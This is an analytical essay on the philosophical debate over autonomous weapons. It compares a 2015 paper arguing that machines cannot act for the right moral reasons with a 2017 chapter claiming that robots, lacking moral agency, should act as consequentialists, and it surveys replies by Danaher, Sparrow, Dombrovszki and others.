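# "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" and the debate on autonomous weapons and acting for the right reasons

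## The two texts and the debate they joined

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human making each decision. Philosophers, roboticists and campaigners disagree about whether an army may ever use one, and much of the disagreement is about what sort of thing would be doing the killing. A soldier can understand why it is wrong to shoot a prisoner, while a machine, on most accounts, can only run a program that keeps it from shooting one. "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", a 2017 book chapter by the philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, examines what that difference means for how robots should behave. Jenkins and Purves had already drawn a conclusion from the same difference in a 2015 paper with Bradley Strawser, and it is in tension with the chapter's conclusion.

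The earlier text, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015), argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgment or act for the right reasons, and that this counts against letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill. In the 2017 chapter, "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argued that because robots are not really moral agents, a robot ethics ought to be consequentialist, according to a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine. Robots should do whatever has the best results, even where it would be wrong for a person to do the same. They added that this does not mean people may create such robots.

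Both arguments start from the premise that autonomous systems are not moral agents, and Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, cite the two texts together in support of this claim. The 2015 paper treats it as a reason to keep machines away from decisions about life and death, while the 2017 chapter concludes that it exempts machines from some of the rules that protect people's lives. A moral agent still has to write the machine's program, which complicates any attempt to reconcile the two by saying that the paper is about whether to deploy a machine and the chapter is about what the machine should do once deployed.

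### Who wrote what

The paper appeared in August 2015 in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. The 2017 text is chapter 17 of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a collection Jenkins edited with Patrick Lin and Keith Abney. The book came out in September 2017, according to Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* page. Jenkins and Purves co-wrote both texts, with Strawser on the paper and Talbot on the chapter. Oxford University Press's contents page lists Talbot first for the chapter and describes Jenkins as a specialist in normative ethics, "especially consequentialism". Talbot works on epistemology and ethics, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Brian Talbot* page, and Purves took his doctorate in the same department in 2013.

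The dates make it unlikely that Jenkins and Purves changed their minds between the two texts. Purves's curriculum vitae lists a talk called "Must robots be consequentialists?" in August 2015, the same month as the earlier paper, and another a year later called "Should we design artificial intelligence to have false moral beliefs?" Titles are thin evidence of what a speaker said, but Purves was evidently working on the later text's question while the earlier paper was going to print.

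Strawser had come to the subject as a defender of military technology. In 2010 he argued for the use of remotely piloted aircraft, on the principle that someone who orders another person to do a good thing must not expose that person to lethal risk for no gain. Purves and colleagues noted that a parallel argument would create a duty to send autonomous weapons in place of soldiers. They called such arguments compelling, even though they objected to the weapons.

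### The moral vocabulary

A single case illustrates most of the terms in the debate. Five patients are dying in a hospital room. A machine can save them by filling the room with a gas, but its fumes will drift into another room and kill a healthy person there. Francis and Karhu report that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson both thought it wrong to start the machine. They were relying on a *constraint*, a moral rule that forbids an act even when the act would have better results. *Deontology* is the family of moral views that accept constraints, so a deontologist can leave the machine off while agreeing that five deaths are worse than one. *Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best results, so a consequentialist will normally start the machine.

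A doctor at the switch is a *moral agent*. She can see that the healthy person's life is a reason to leave the machine off, she can leave it off for that reason, and other people can hold her responsible if she starts it. Francis and Karhu deny that the autonomous systems engineers can build today are moral agents. They write that such a system cannot have moral duties, respond to them or bear responsibility for its behaviour, and that nothing can make it better or worse off. The 2017 thesis implies that if one of these systems were at the switch instead of the doctor, it should, on the face of it, start the machine.

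"Should" can mean different things when applied to a machine. Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread, meaning that a toaster that doesn't is defective. Francis and Karhu point out that in this sense a weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised person orders it to, even at an innocent civilian, so this sense of "ought" is no guide to morality. Purves and colleagues had admitted in 2015 that asking what a driverless car should do might sound like asking what an avalanche should do. They offered two ways to paraphrase the question, as asking either which movement of the car would have the morally better outcome or what the programmers should have designed the car to do. These can have different answers, because moral rules may apply to the programmers even if they do not apply to the car.

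A *pro tanto* objection is a moral consideration that counts against an act but can be outweighed by others. If I have promised to meet a friend at noon, the promise is a pro tanto reason against stopping to help at a road accident. I should stop anyway, but the promise still counts, which is why I owe my friend an explanation. Purves and colleagues claimed only that their objection to autonomous weapons was pro tanto. They accepted that a weapon that behaved far better than human soldiers might be the right one to use, all things considered.

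The remaining distinction is between conforming to morality and acting for moral reasons. John Danaher illustrates it with invented figures in *Should we stop killer robots*, a 2015 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. A human soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks a wrong target 20% of the time. An autonomous weapon picks a wrong target 5% of the time, although no moral reason guides it. The weapon conforms to morality better, but only the soldier ever spares someone because it is right. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, draws the same line between acting according to ethical principles and acting from them. He thinks robots may someday do both, whereas Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought they could not.

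### Arkin, Sparrow and the campaign for a ban

The optimists' case came chiefly from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he proposed that lethal robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do, and that fewer noncombatants would die if engineers reached this goal, even imperfectly. He drew the article mainly from his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* explains that Arkin asked only that a robot do better than the average soldier, whom he judged mainly by a study the US Army's medical command conducted during the Iraq War. The paper calls the study's results staggering: soldiers admitted to war crimes, reported seeing others that nobody had recorded, and often did not know what a war crime was.

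The survey is good evidence that soldiers could do better, but it cannot show that robots would. Arkin relied on forecasts about technology for that half of his case. The forecasts do have some basis. Robots do not get tired, bored, hungry or angry, and Purves and colleagues, acknowledging Arkin, conceded that this would probably make them more efficient than people in many wartime situations.

Sceptics could grant Arkin his forecast and still object. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally count as a war crime. His example is an aircraft, under the control of a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Had a human pilot done it, a court would try the pilot. The argument then goes through the candidates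 for the dock. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set it out as a trilemma:

- The designers built the machine to learn from experience and adapt in ways that nobody scripted, so they could neither predict nor control what it did.
- The commander who sent it out stands to it roughly as an officer stands to a subordinate, and an officer answers for her orders but not for a subordinate's departures from them.
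- The machine cannot take the blame, because blame and punishment make sense only for something that can suffer or have its desires frustrated. A machine complex enough for that would probably be a full moral agent whose life mattered, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would save nothing.

Sparrow argued that someone must be responsible for a killing in war, and that in these cases no one can be. He concluded that an army may not fight with weapons that will routinely produce such killings. He compared the machines with child soldiers, who are independent enough that others are not responsible for what they do, but not competent enough to be responsible themselves. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap".

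Simpson and Müller, whose reply appeared in the same month as the paper by Purves and colleagues, used the comparison with children against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults under him are clearly responsible for the killings by its child soldiers. Those men wanted unjust killings, but an adult can be responsible without intending harm. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent and is responsible if she crashes. In both cases an adult knowingly entrusts a dangerous task to someone not yet fit for it, and a commander who launches a nearly autonomous weapon does much the same.

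Simpson and Müller did allow for a different gap. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Societies accept such risks from bridges and medicines, and Simpson and Müller thought societies could also accept them from weapons that spread risk fairly. Their reply seems to me stronger than Sparrow's argument, because his commander chooses to use a machine she knows is unpredictable.

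Simpson and Müller describe Arkin's case for autonomous weapons as consequentialist: using robots is justified if fewer people would die than if soldiers fought. They reached a similar verdict from just war theory, the body of thought about when states may fight and how, in which total welfare alone does not settle what is permissible. People who accept moral constraints on promoting welfare can therefore defend these weapons too.

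Campaigners, meanwhile, wanted a treaty. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (Howard 2022) reports that Human Rights Watch called for a global ban in 2012 and that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was founded that October. In 2015 tens of thousands of people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, signed a call by the Future of Life Institute to ban only offensive autonomous weapons. By then states were discussing a ban under the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Campaign said on its website that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line". It supported this claim largely by listing things that machines would do badly, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

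### Two tests for an objection

A similar mismatch bothered Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who shared the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons but thought most of the arguments against them were poor. As Danaher recounts in Philosophical Disquisitions, they found two faults in the existing objections, and a better objection would have to avoid both.

A good objection to autonomous weapons should not be contingent on defects that engineers might repair. Much of the case from Human Rights Watch is. As Dombrovszki (2021) summarises it in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, machines will lack the sensors and the powers of interpretation to recognise a soldier who is surrendering, a guerrilla out of uniform or a civilian who has taken up arms. Better machines would remove that objection. Human Rights Watch made a stronger argument when it said that weighing proportionate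 force is by nature subjective and dependent on context, because this is a claim about the task and would still apply if the hardware improved.

Purves and colleagues wrote that their claims, if right, would "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality". They used "non-contingent reason" to mean a reason that is always present, though weightier reasons may sometimes defeat it, so their objection need not always win.

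The other test is that an objection to autonomous weapons should, if possible, not also apply to driverless cars. The authors saw why most people welcome such cars. They cited reports that Google's had covered more than 700,000 miles on public roads without an accident, when a human driver would expect about two and a half over that distance. An argument that condemns the cars along with the weapons is probably too broad. Dombrovszki shows how easily an objection to the weapons can extend to the cars. Hackers can attack both. A car in city traffic must read a police officer's hand signals and allow for drivers who break the rules, which he thinks is no easier than telling soldiers from civilians. Sparrow's question does no better on this test, because someone also has to answer for a pedestrian killed by a driverless car. Philosophers who discuss such deaths try to settle who is responsible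 instead of calling for a ban on the cars.

Purves and colleagues saw it as a virtue if an objection to autonomous weapons did not also apply to peaceful machines, but they did not insist on this. They allowed that any sound argument against autonomous weapons might also apply to some peaceful machines.

Their objection was not meant to depend on the state of technology, so they could direct it at weapons that nobody had built. No weapon in use in 2015 was autonomous in their sense. The nearest was the Phalanx, a gun that defends American and British warships and has a mode that its users call autonomous. Arkin used the word more loosely when he said, in remarks published by the Naval Postgraduate School, that "lethal autonomy is already here". The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition is also broad, covering any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further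 human intervention, even if a human supervisor can override it. Dombrovszki counts the Phalanx and the Israeli Harop as supervised weapons of that sort, and in 2021 he still described weapons with no human supervisor as "yet to be developed".

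## The 2015 argument that weapons should not kill without moral reasons

Purves and colleagues made two objections of their own to autonomous weapons. The codifiability objection is that a machine cannot work out what morality requires, because nobody can write moral judgment as a program. The right-reasons objection is that even a machine that always did what morality requires would have no moral reason for doing it, and that this counts against letting it decide whom to kill. Machine learning has greatly weakened the codifiability objection, so their case now depends mostly on the right-reasons objection.

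### Writing moral judgment down

Danaher sets out the codifiability objection in Philosophical Disquisitions roughly like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it down completely as rules that need no further judgment to apply.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

The conclusion about weapons requires a further premise from just war theory, that whoever decides to kill in a war must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

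Purves and colleagues argued mainly that moral judgment cannot be codified as rules. They spent little time on the claim that machines need such rules, which seemed to follow from the way computers run on step-by-step instructions. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further with moral particularism, the view that people with good moral judgment respond to the details of each case without applying general principles at all. For instance, a superior officer's order is usually a reason to do what it says, but an order to shoot prisoners may be no reason at all to shoot them.

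Even philosophers who believe in moral principles often agree that principles are not enough. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that nobody could write rules of conduct that never need exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks right acts are those that the best set of rules would allow, says that it can take sensitivity and imagination just to tell whether a rule applies. The authors cite both, but Mill's remark supports their argument less than McDowell's does, because a programmer can write a rule with many exceptions as long as the list of exceptions is finite.

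*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) discusses an example of this difficulty, a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. The rule is very strict if the standard of reasonableness is high, but permits nearly anything if it is low. Soldiers rely on their sense of how people around them use the word "reasonable", and a programmer would have to find a way to put that sense into a machine. Schieman thinks researchers might eventually manage this.

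Purves and colleagues thought computers would never be capable of moral judgment. They relied on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the ambitions of artificial intelligence, who argued that a list of explicit instructions could not reproduce the tacit knowledge people use when they decide what to do. Purves and colleagues did not commit themselves to one account of moral judgment. It might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions against each other until they fit. They believed a computer could have none of these.

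### Learning from examples

Danaher replies in Philosophical Disquisitions that programmers do not have to write the moral rules themselves. In machine learning, they write a procedure for finding patterns, and the system uses it to infer its own principles from many sample cases. Engineers might also one day emulate a human brain in silicon, without having to state any moral principles.

Zac Cogley makes a similar reply in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, where he calls the rule-following picture of artificial intelligence outdated. His main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. He says a network that learns chess becomes sensitive to things like the safety of the king, and stores what it has learned in its structure rather than as sentences. He suspects that much human moral judgment works the same way; people don't consult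 a principle before recoiling at the thought of someone abusing a puppy.

Cogley also describes how engineers might train a weapon, borrowing Noah Goodall's proposal for driverless cars. Goodall would train a neural network on simulations and on recordings of real crashes and near misses, and have people score the possible actions as morally better or worse. An army could do the same with battlefield recordings.

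This defeats the premise that machines need codifiable rules, if "codifiable" means what McDowell and Dancy would have meant by it. Engineers can train a network without being able to write the rules down. A defender of the premise might answer that a trained network is still a program, a very long list of numbers with fixed instructions for combining them. If a network exercised moral judgment, then moral judgment would be codifiable after all. But this broader sense of "codifiable" weakens the case for the other premise, that morality is not codifiable. McDowell and Dancy's reasons for thinking that nobody can state morality in rules a person could follow don't show that no calculation, however long, could reach a good person's verdicts.

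Machine learning does not show that machines can exercise moral judgment. Goodall's network would learn which actions the human scorers approve of, and it might match their scores without understanding why they gave them. It might also fail badly in a situation unlike any of the recordings. Cogley admits that the robots he describes are a long way off, and he agrees with the 2015 paper that it would be wrong to deploy sophisticated weapons that are insensitive to moral considerations. He disagrees only with the claim that engineers could never build weapons that are sensitive to them.

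Purves and colleagues admitted that they might be wrong about machines or about whether moral judgment can be codified, but replied that such claims are always true if they are true at all. Danaher is rightly unimpressed, since a claim of that kind can still have little evidence behind it. He finds it plausible that moral judgment can't be codified but would not bet his life on it.

### Three kinds of mistake

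Even if machines cannot exercise moral judgment, an army might still prefer them if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The 2015 paper takes this possibility seriously and distinguishes three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake when he gets the facts wrong, such as taking a journalist's camera for a rocket launcher. He makes a moral mistake if he knows that a shell will kill the family next door and wrongly decides that the target justifies their deaths. He makes a practical mistake if he rightly decides to hold fire but his finger is already on the trigger and he reacts too late.

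Purves and colleagues granted that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do, but they objected that machines would continue to make moral ones.

Danaher's example of a soldier and a machine weakens that complaint. In a hundred attacks, the soldier picks 20 wrong targets, all through empirical or practical mistakes, and the machine picks 5. Even in the worst case for the machine, where all 5 of its errors are moral, sending it prevents 15 wrongful attacks. It is hard to see why 15 people should die so that the remaining mistakes are of a better kind. Danaher adds that many real soldiers have poor moral judgment, which strengthens the case for the machine.

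An objection based only on mistakes would therefore fail if the machine were accurate enough. The 2015 argument also had to apply to the 95 attacks in which the machine picked the right target.

### The racist and the sociopath

The right-reasons objection applies to autonomous weapons. Madock (2024) explains in *Robot warfare* that the objection is supposed to hold even if someone codified the true moral theory, because a machine running that theory would not be acting on any reasons.

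The 2015 paper uses the example of a racist soldier to show why this matters. His country is fighting a just war against an army drawn largely from an ethnic group he hates, and he enlists so that he can kill its members. He attacks only legitimate targets and uses no more force than the rules allow. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him. In reply to the objection that his motives are his own business as long as he behaves, the paper describes a variation in which the state deliberately recruits such men, so that their racism becomes part of its policy.

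A machine does not hate anyone, however, so the racist is a poor comparison. Purves and colleagues next described a sociopath who gets no pleasure from hurting people but does not see the harm he does as a reason to stop. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers while keeping to the rules. He is good at it because he is indifferent to the harm. They argued that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

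Scientists disagree about whether psychopaths fail to appreciate moral reasons or recognise them and don't care. The authors simply assumed the former, which is closer to the case of a machine. They also acknowledged that some sociopaths get into every army because recruiters struggle to screen them out. But they thought that foreseeing this was different from adopting a policy of fighting wars with large numbers of sociopaths, and buying autonomous weapons would be a policy.

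Just war theory seemed to support the intuition. It traditionally requires right intention: a state that goes to war must have a just cause and fight because of it, not use it as a pretext. The 2015 paper extended this requirement from the decision to go to war to each decision to kill. Dombrovszki points out that the extension is not part of the traditional theory, although the paper could cite Thomas Nagel in support. Nagel held that hostility is a relation between persons and that something about the person under attack has to justify it, so a general gain in welfare is not enough.

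They also borrowed an example to show that motives can change what someone is doing. A man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, but if he gives her the same flowers only to make her boyfriend jealous, he acts spitefully.

Wood (2018), in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, objects that the 2015 argument rests on a confusion between what makes an agent good and what makes an act good. He thinks a soldier's reasons matter only because they affect how he behaves. This would account for much of the unease about the two soldiers. Readers accept for the sake of argument that the racist follows the rules, but a real racist soldier is more likely than others to break them, and that is hard to ignore. The flowers example does little to answer Wood. Giving flowers out of spite makes the man a worse person, but it is not obvious that he wrongs anyone by doing it.

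The case of the sociopath is harder to dismiss. Purves and colleagues compare the unease about him with Bernard Williams's complaint about utilitarianism. Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who can save a group of captives from execution by killing one of them himself. Williams thought the utilitarian answer, that Jim should do it, was "probably right", but he objected that utilitarians treat it as obvious. The sociopath finds every killing obvious, and even if he kills only people he is permitted to kill, he has missed something about what he is doing. That may be enough for a pro tanto objection, though it does not establish how strong the objection is.

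### What it takes to act for a reason

Purves and colleagues argue that a weapon that stops firing when its camera detects a white flag does not take the flag as a reason to stop. The flag makes the weapon stop, as a thermostat's reading makes a boiler stop. Their argument draws on philosophical accounts of what it is to take something as a reason. For T. M. Scanlon, a person does so by having a belief-like attitude that the thing counts in favour of acting. For Mark Schroeder, the thing has to strike her as salient, so that she finds herself thinking about it when she thinks about the act. Purves and colleagues say that artificial intelligence can have neither attitude. This put them in direct disagreement with Sparrow, who had assumed that intelligent weapons would have beliefs and desires in at least some loose sense.

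The claim is plausible for the narrow systems the authors had in mind, which could not play chess or hold a conversation. But the authors wanted an objection to every future weapon, and for more capable machines the claim depends on disputed questions in the philosophy of mind. The right-reasons objection still stands without the codifiability objection, but some of the same doubts apply to it.

Towards the end of the paper, the authors considered what would follow if they were wrong and a machine could be an excellent moral agent. This prospect troubled them for a different reason: if the machine judged better than people do, people might be obliged to hand over all their moral decisions to it, and so lose much of their control over their own lives.

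### Landmines and the weight of the objection

Landmines illustrate how other considerations can outweigh a pro tanto objection. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, but an engineer might add sensors and software so that it spared civilians. A referee evidently asked whether the 2015 argument would oblige armies to keep using ordinary mines. Purves and colleagues conceded that the argument counts against the clever mine and not the ordinary one, because only the clever mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. But an ordinary mine kills indiscriminately, which is a serious objection to it, and the clever mine would be morally better in that respect. Whether to use the clever mine depends on how these considerations balance.

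The same goes for weapons in general, and Danaher's machine, which makes a quarter as many errors as the soldier, might well be permissible. Madock overlooks this when he argues that the objection leads to absurdity. He imagines two nations that agree to settle a war with a battle between machines in an empty zone where no one can be harmed, and he says that even this would be wrong on the 2015 argument. That doesn't follow, because the objection is pro tanto and saving so many lives could outweigh it. In any case, machines that destroy only other machines are not deciding whether anyone lives or dies.

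The word "choose" causes the authors more trouble. They say that the clever mine chooses its victims but cannot take anything as a reason. If choosing means only that the mine's software sorts people into those it will kill and those it will not, then the mine does something like what a tripwire does, only more accurately, and it is unclear why greater accuracy should raise a new moral objection. If choosing means more than that, the authors need to explain how something can choose without having reasons. The human sociopath does not raise this problem, because he plainly has beliefs and makes choices, and his only defect is that moral considerations play no part in them.

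The paper also offers some evidence that the objection carries little weight. It recasts the objection in terms of moral worth, which an act has when someone does it for the reasons that make it right, and says that machines cannot perform acts with moral worth. A footnote describes a "merit gap", where a machine behaves admirably and nobody deserves the praise, and calls this much less serious than having nobody to blame. But moral worth is a large part of what people are praised for. If it hardly matters that nobody earns the praise, the absence of moral worth may not matter much either.

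### Real soldiers

The sociopath compares badly with a conscientious soldier, but an army's actual alternative to machines is the troops it has. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, accepts that autonomous weapons do not act for the right reasons but argues that they may still be preferable. Regular troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, and some will kill out of hatred or revenge. A machine cannot act for right or wrong reasons, so Young thinks it is morally better to send the machine. Considering reasons alone, he would prefer human troops only if they were ideal, and he notes that even this preference is open to challenge if machines would save lives.

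Suppose that of 100 soldiers, 90 kill for the right reasons and 10 kill out of hatred. Replacing them all with machines would remove the 10 bad cases but also the 90 good ones. To favour the machines on grounds of reasons alone, one has to think that killing for a wrong reason is much worse than killing for none. Defenders of the 2015 argument could test that view by replacing the machines with 100 obedient sociopaths. If people would still prefer the soldiers, as many would, Young's ranking needs more defence. But Young is right that a machine's lack of moral reasons does not show that soldiers are better, because soldiers often lack them too and sometimes act on bad ones instead.

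Dombrovszki doubts that ordinary soldiers need right intentions. In an army, commanders bear the responsibility, so it may be enough if they give their orders for the right reasons. He adds that militaries want these machines to be insensitive to moral considerations, since they build them to follow directions precisely, and he calls this insensitivity "not a bug, but a feature". That explains why armies might want the weapons, but a state could give the same reason for wanting a regiment of sociopaths. His point about commanders is better, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon usually won't know which people it will attack, so her reasons justify the mission and not any particular killing. But gunners who shell a position beyond the horizon often don't know whom they will hit either, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason.

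### Driverless cars

A driverless car may also have to decide who lives. If its brakes fail, it might hit one pedestrian or swerve into two others, and either way it would not be acting for a moral reason. The right-reasons objection therefore seems to apply to cars, though its authors had hoped to exempt them.

They gave two reasons for treating driverless cars differently. People build the cars for a peaceful purpose, to make travel safer, but build autonomous weapons to kill. A car will also rarely have to choose between lives, while a weapon will make lethal decisions all the time.

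Dombrovszki finds neither ground persuasive. On frequency, he argues that enemy combatants are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should include only the civilians a weapon kills by accident, and by that measure weapons are not much worse than cars. He also asks how many lethal decisions by a machine are too many. As for the purpose of the weapons, he replies that a state fighting a just war may deploy them to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner, which are good aims too.

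Dombrovszki's argument about frequency fails because it leaves legitimate combatants out of the count. The sociopathic soldier kills only legitimate combatants, and the point of the 2015 argument is that something is wrong with those killings. Dombrovszki can reject that point, but he has to do so before he can exclude the combatants. The 2015 argument also doesn't need to set a maximum number of lethal decisions. If each one counts against using a machine to some degree, the objection to a weapon that makes thousands is stronger than the objection to a car that makes one in its working life. Dombrovszki's reply about purpose is better, because it shows that a peaceful aim cannot be what distinguishes cars from weapons. The difference may lie in the means. A weapon protects people by killing others, while no one has to die for a car to get its passengers home safely.

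If the distinction between weapons and cars failed, Purves and colleagues were prepared to hold cars to the same standard, and they thought it plausible that no autonomous system could meet that standard for life-and-death decisions. This largely answers the charge of bias, at least against them. But their objection to cars would also be pro tanto, so a large enough fall in road deaths would presumably outweigh it. An autonomous weapon that spared enough civilians could then be defended in a similar way, and whether any weapon will do so is the kind of question about future technology that they had tried to avoid.

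## Why the 2017 chapter says moral constraints do not bind robots

The 2017 argument that robots should do whatever has the best results depends on what "should" can mean for something without duties, and on whether machines must always lack moral agency.

### From no consciousness to no constraints

In an abstract on PhilPeople, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that if robots are not phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one, then there is good reason to believe that they lack the mental capacities agency requires. They hold that deontological requirements apply only to moral agents. They conclude that these requirements do not apply to robots, which should therefore be consequentialists, "even if consequentialism is false".

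The claim that constraints apply only to moral agents is hard to dispute. A boulder that rolls onto a hiker has not broken the rule against killing the innocent, because it cannot follow or break rules. The claim about consciousness is more open to question. The abstract's wording is cautious, but Anđelić (2017), in a review of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, quotes the book as stating more firmly that, without phenomenal consciousness, robots "lack the mental capacities required for agency".

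Deontologists often agree with consequentialists about which results are better, and object only when getting those results would break a constraint. If constraints do not apply to robots, a deontologist seems to have no objection to a robot doing whatever has the best results, even though the robot would then be following a moral theory the deontologist considers false.

Francis and Karhu report an example from Talbot and colleagues in which killing one person would relieve a billion people's headaches. Talbot and colleagues used it in an argument about programmers, but it also illustrates their main thesis. Suppose a medical robot can add a drug to the water supply that will cure a billion headaches but kill one person who is allergic to it. Many deontologists would forbid a doctor to add the drug, however many headaches it would cure. According to the thesis, the robot should add it if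 a billion headaches are together worse than one death.

A deontologist could reply that no number of headaches is as bad as a death, but a consequentialist can hold that view too, because it is about which results are better. If the drug would instead save two other patients' lives, nearly everyone will agree about which result is better, and the robot should kill one patient to save two.

The last step of the argument has a gap. Consequentialism also imposes a moral requirement, which is to always bring about the best results, so the reasoning that exempts robots from deontology seems to exempt them from consequentialism too. If a robot cannot have a duty to refrain from killing, it is hard to see how it could have a duty to cure headaches.

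The argument works better if "should" does not express a duty. In his Oxford thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes between ranking states of the world and calling actions right or wrong. A world of a million happy people is better than a world of a million unhappy ones, but no one has done wrong unless an agent brought about the unhappy world. Similarly, it might be better if the drug got into the water, whoever put it there, but the doctor would do wrong by adding it and the robot would not. This claim is weaker than "robots should be consequentialists" suggests, but the premises support it.

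### What an avalanche should do

The 2015 comparison between a driverless car and an avalanche raises the same problem. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser kept asking what the car should do because they found that wording simpler and thought it coherent. It is coherent if it means which movement of the car would have the better outcome. In this sense, an avalanche heading for five skiers "should" veer off and bury one skier instead, and nobody thinks the snow would wrong her. But if the question is only about outcomes, constraints cannot be part of the answer, so the 2017 thesis is close to trivial on this reading. Their other paraphrase is what the programmers should have designed the car to do, and constraints apply to programmers because they are people.

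These paraphrases suggest a way to reconcile the two texts. The 2015 objection is to an army's decision to let a machine choose whom to kill, while the 2017 thesis is about how it would be best for the machine to behave. Someone can think that the army should never have sent the weapon and also that, now it is in the field, it would be better for it to kill fewer people.

That removes the outright contradiction, but the standards for a machine's behaviour still differ between the texts. Suppose a weapon could end a siege early, and save hundreds of lives, by shooting a civilian doctor who is keeping the defenders fit to fight. The rules of war forbid a soldier to shoot her. By the standards of the 2015 paper, shooting her would be a moral mistake of the kind its authors expected machines to keep making. On the 2017 thesis, the weapon makes a mistake only if it spares her. Jenkins and Purves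 can hold both views only if a machine's "moral mistake" is a mistake by the people who programmed it or sent it.

Francis and Karhu prefer not to ask what autonomous systems ought to do, and call such talk "misleading at best". They write that even if some sense of "ought" applies to a machine, it is not the sense in which people have moral obligations, so there is no reason to expect that a machine ought to do what a person in its place ought to do. Talbot and colleagues could accept that, since it is close to their own thesis. But it also means that "robots should be consequentialists" imposes no moral obligation on robots, so if it is to guide anyone, it has to guide the people who build them.

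### Asking for reasons from something that is not an agent

Avalanches also pose a problem for the 2015 paper. Nobody objects that an avalanche buries people without a moral reason. If a weapon is no more an agent than an avalanche, its lack of moral reasons seems no defect either. But if it is enough of an agent for its reasons to matter, constraints may apply to it too, and the 2017 thesis fails. Purves and colleagues partly noticed this problem in their footnote on the merit gap, where they wondered whether the gap's apparent harmlessness pointed to "an inconsistency in our attribution of agency to autonomous systems".

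One possible reply is that the demand to act for the right reasons applies to the army rather than the robot. If a court decided sentences by rolling dice, the dice would do nothing wrong, but the court would wrong the defendant, because it owes her a judge who can consider her case. An army might likewise owe the people it attacks a decision by someone who can see their lives as a reason to hold fire. Semler defends a version of this view, arguing that delegating a moral decision to a machine is wrong, even if the machine is accurate, because it replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, suggests that people's interest in having a fellow human pass sentence on them might be decisive, whereas nobody needs a human to sort the recycling.

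This reply reconciles the 2015 objection with the claim that machines are not agents. But that makes it harder to explain why the objection should apply to a smart landmine and not to an ordinary one, since both kill without anyone deciding that the particular victim should die.

Jenkins and Purves returned to the subject between the two texts, in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016). They argued that programmers will face serious difficulties whether or not their machines are conscious. Robots may lack capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. Robustly intelligent machines would ease that concern, but they might have moral standing, and then it would be troubling to create them to do our bidding. Either way, they thought, it would be hard to program machines to make moral decisions reliably.

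The 2016 paper gives a different main reason why machines fall short. In 2015 the main obstacle was that nobody could codify moral judgment. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that the 2015 paper mentioned conscious experience as a plausible requirement of moral judgment but did not insist on it. By 2017 the whole argument started from consciousness. The dilemma may also explain the appeal of consequentialism for robots. If a machine without consciousness cannot deliberate as people do, one solution is to judge it by its results instead.

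### The victims of a machine without duties

Eggert accepts that today's machines have no duties and asks what this means for the people they harm. On the usual view, someone violates your right not to be harmed by breaching a duty not to harm you. A driverless car has no duties to breach, so if it runs over an innocent pedestrian, it is unclear whether anything has violated her rights. Often a designer or operator will have violated them. Eggert focuses on cases where the machine acts so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a human breach of duty, and she considers three answers.

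One answer is that the pedestrian was unlucky, as if lightning had struck her. Eggert finds this inadequate because people can normally claim compensation when their rights are violated, and a theory of harm by machines should not lightly give up that claim. She says the car is like neither a reckless driver nor a trolley set rolling by the wind.

Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a thing can violate rights without being a moral agent, which would give the pedestrian a stronger claim to compensation. Jeff McMahan objected that moral constraints cannot apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. Eggert suspects that Thomson's view would work for machines only if philosophers invented a new category of agent that can violate duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them.

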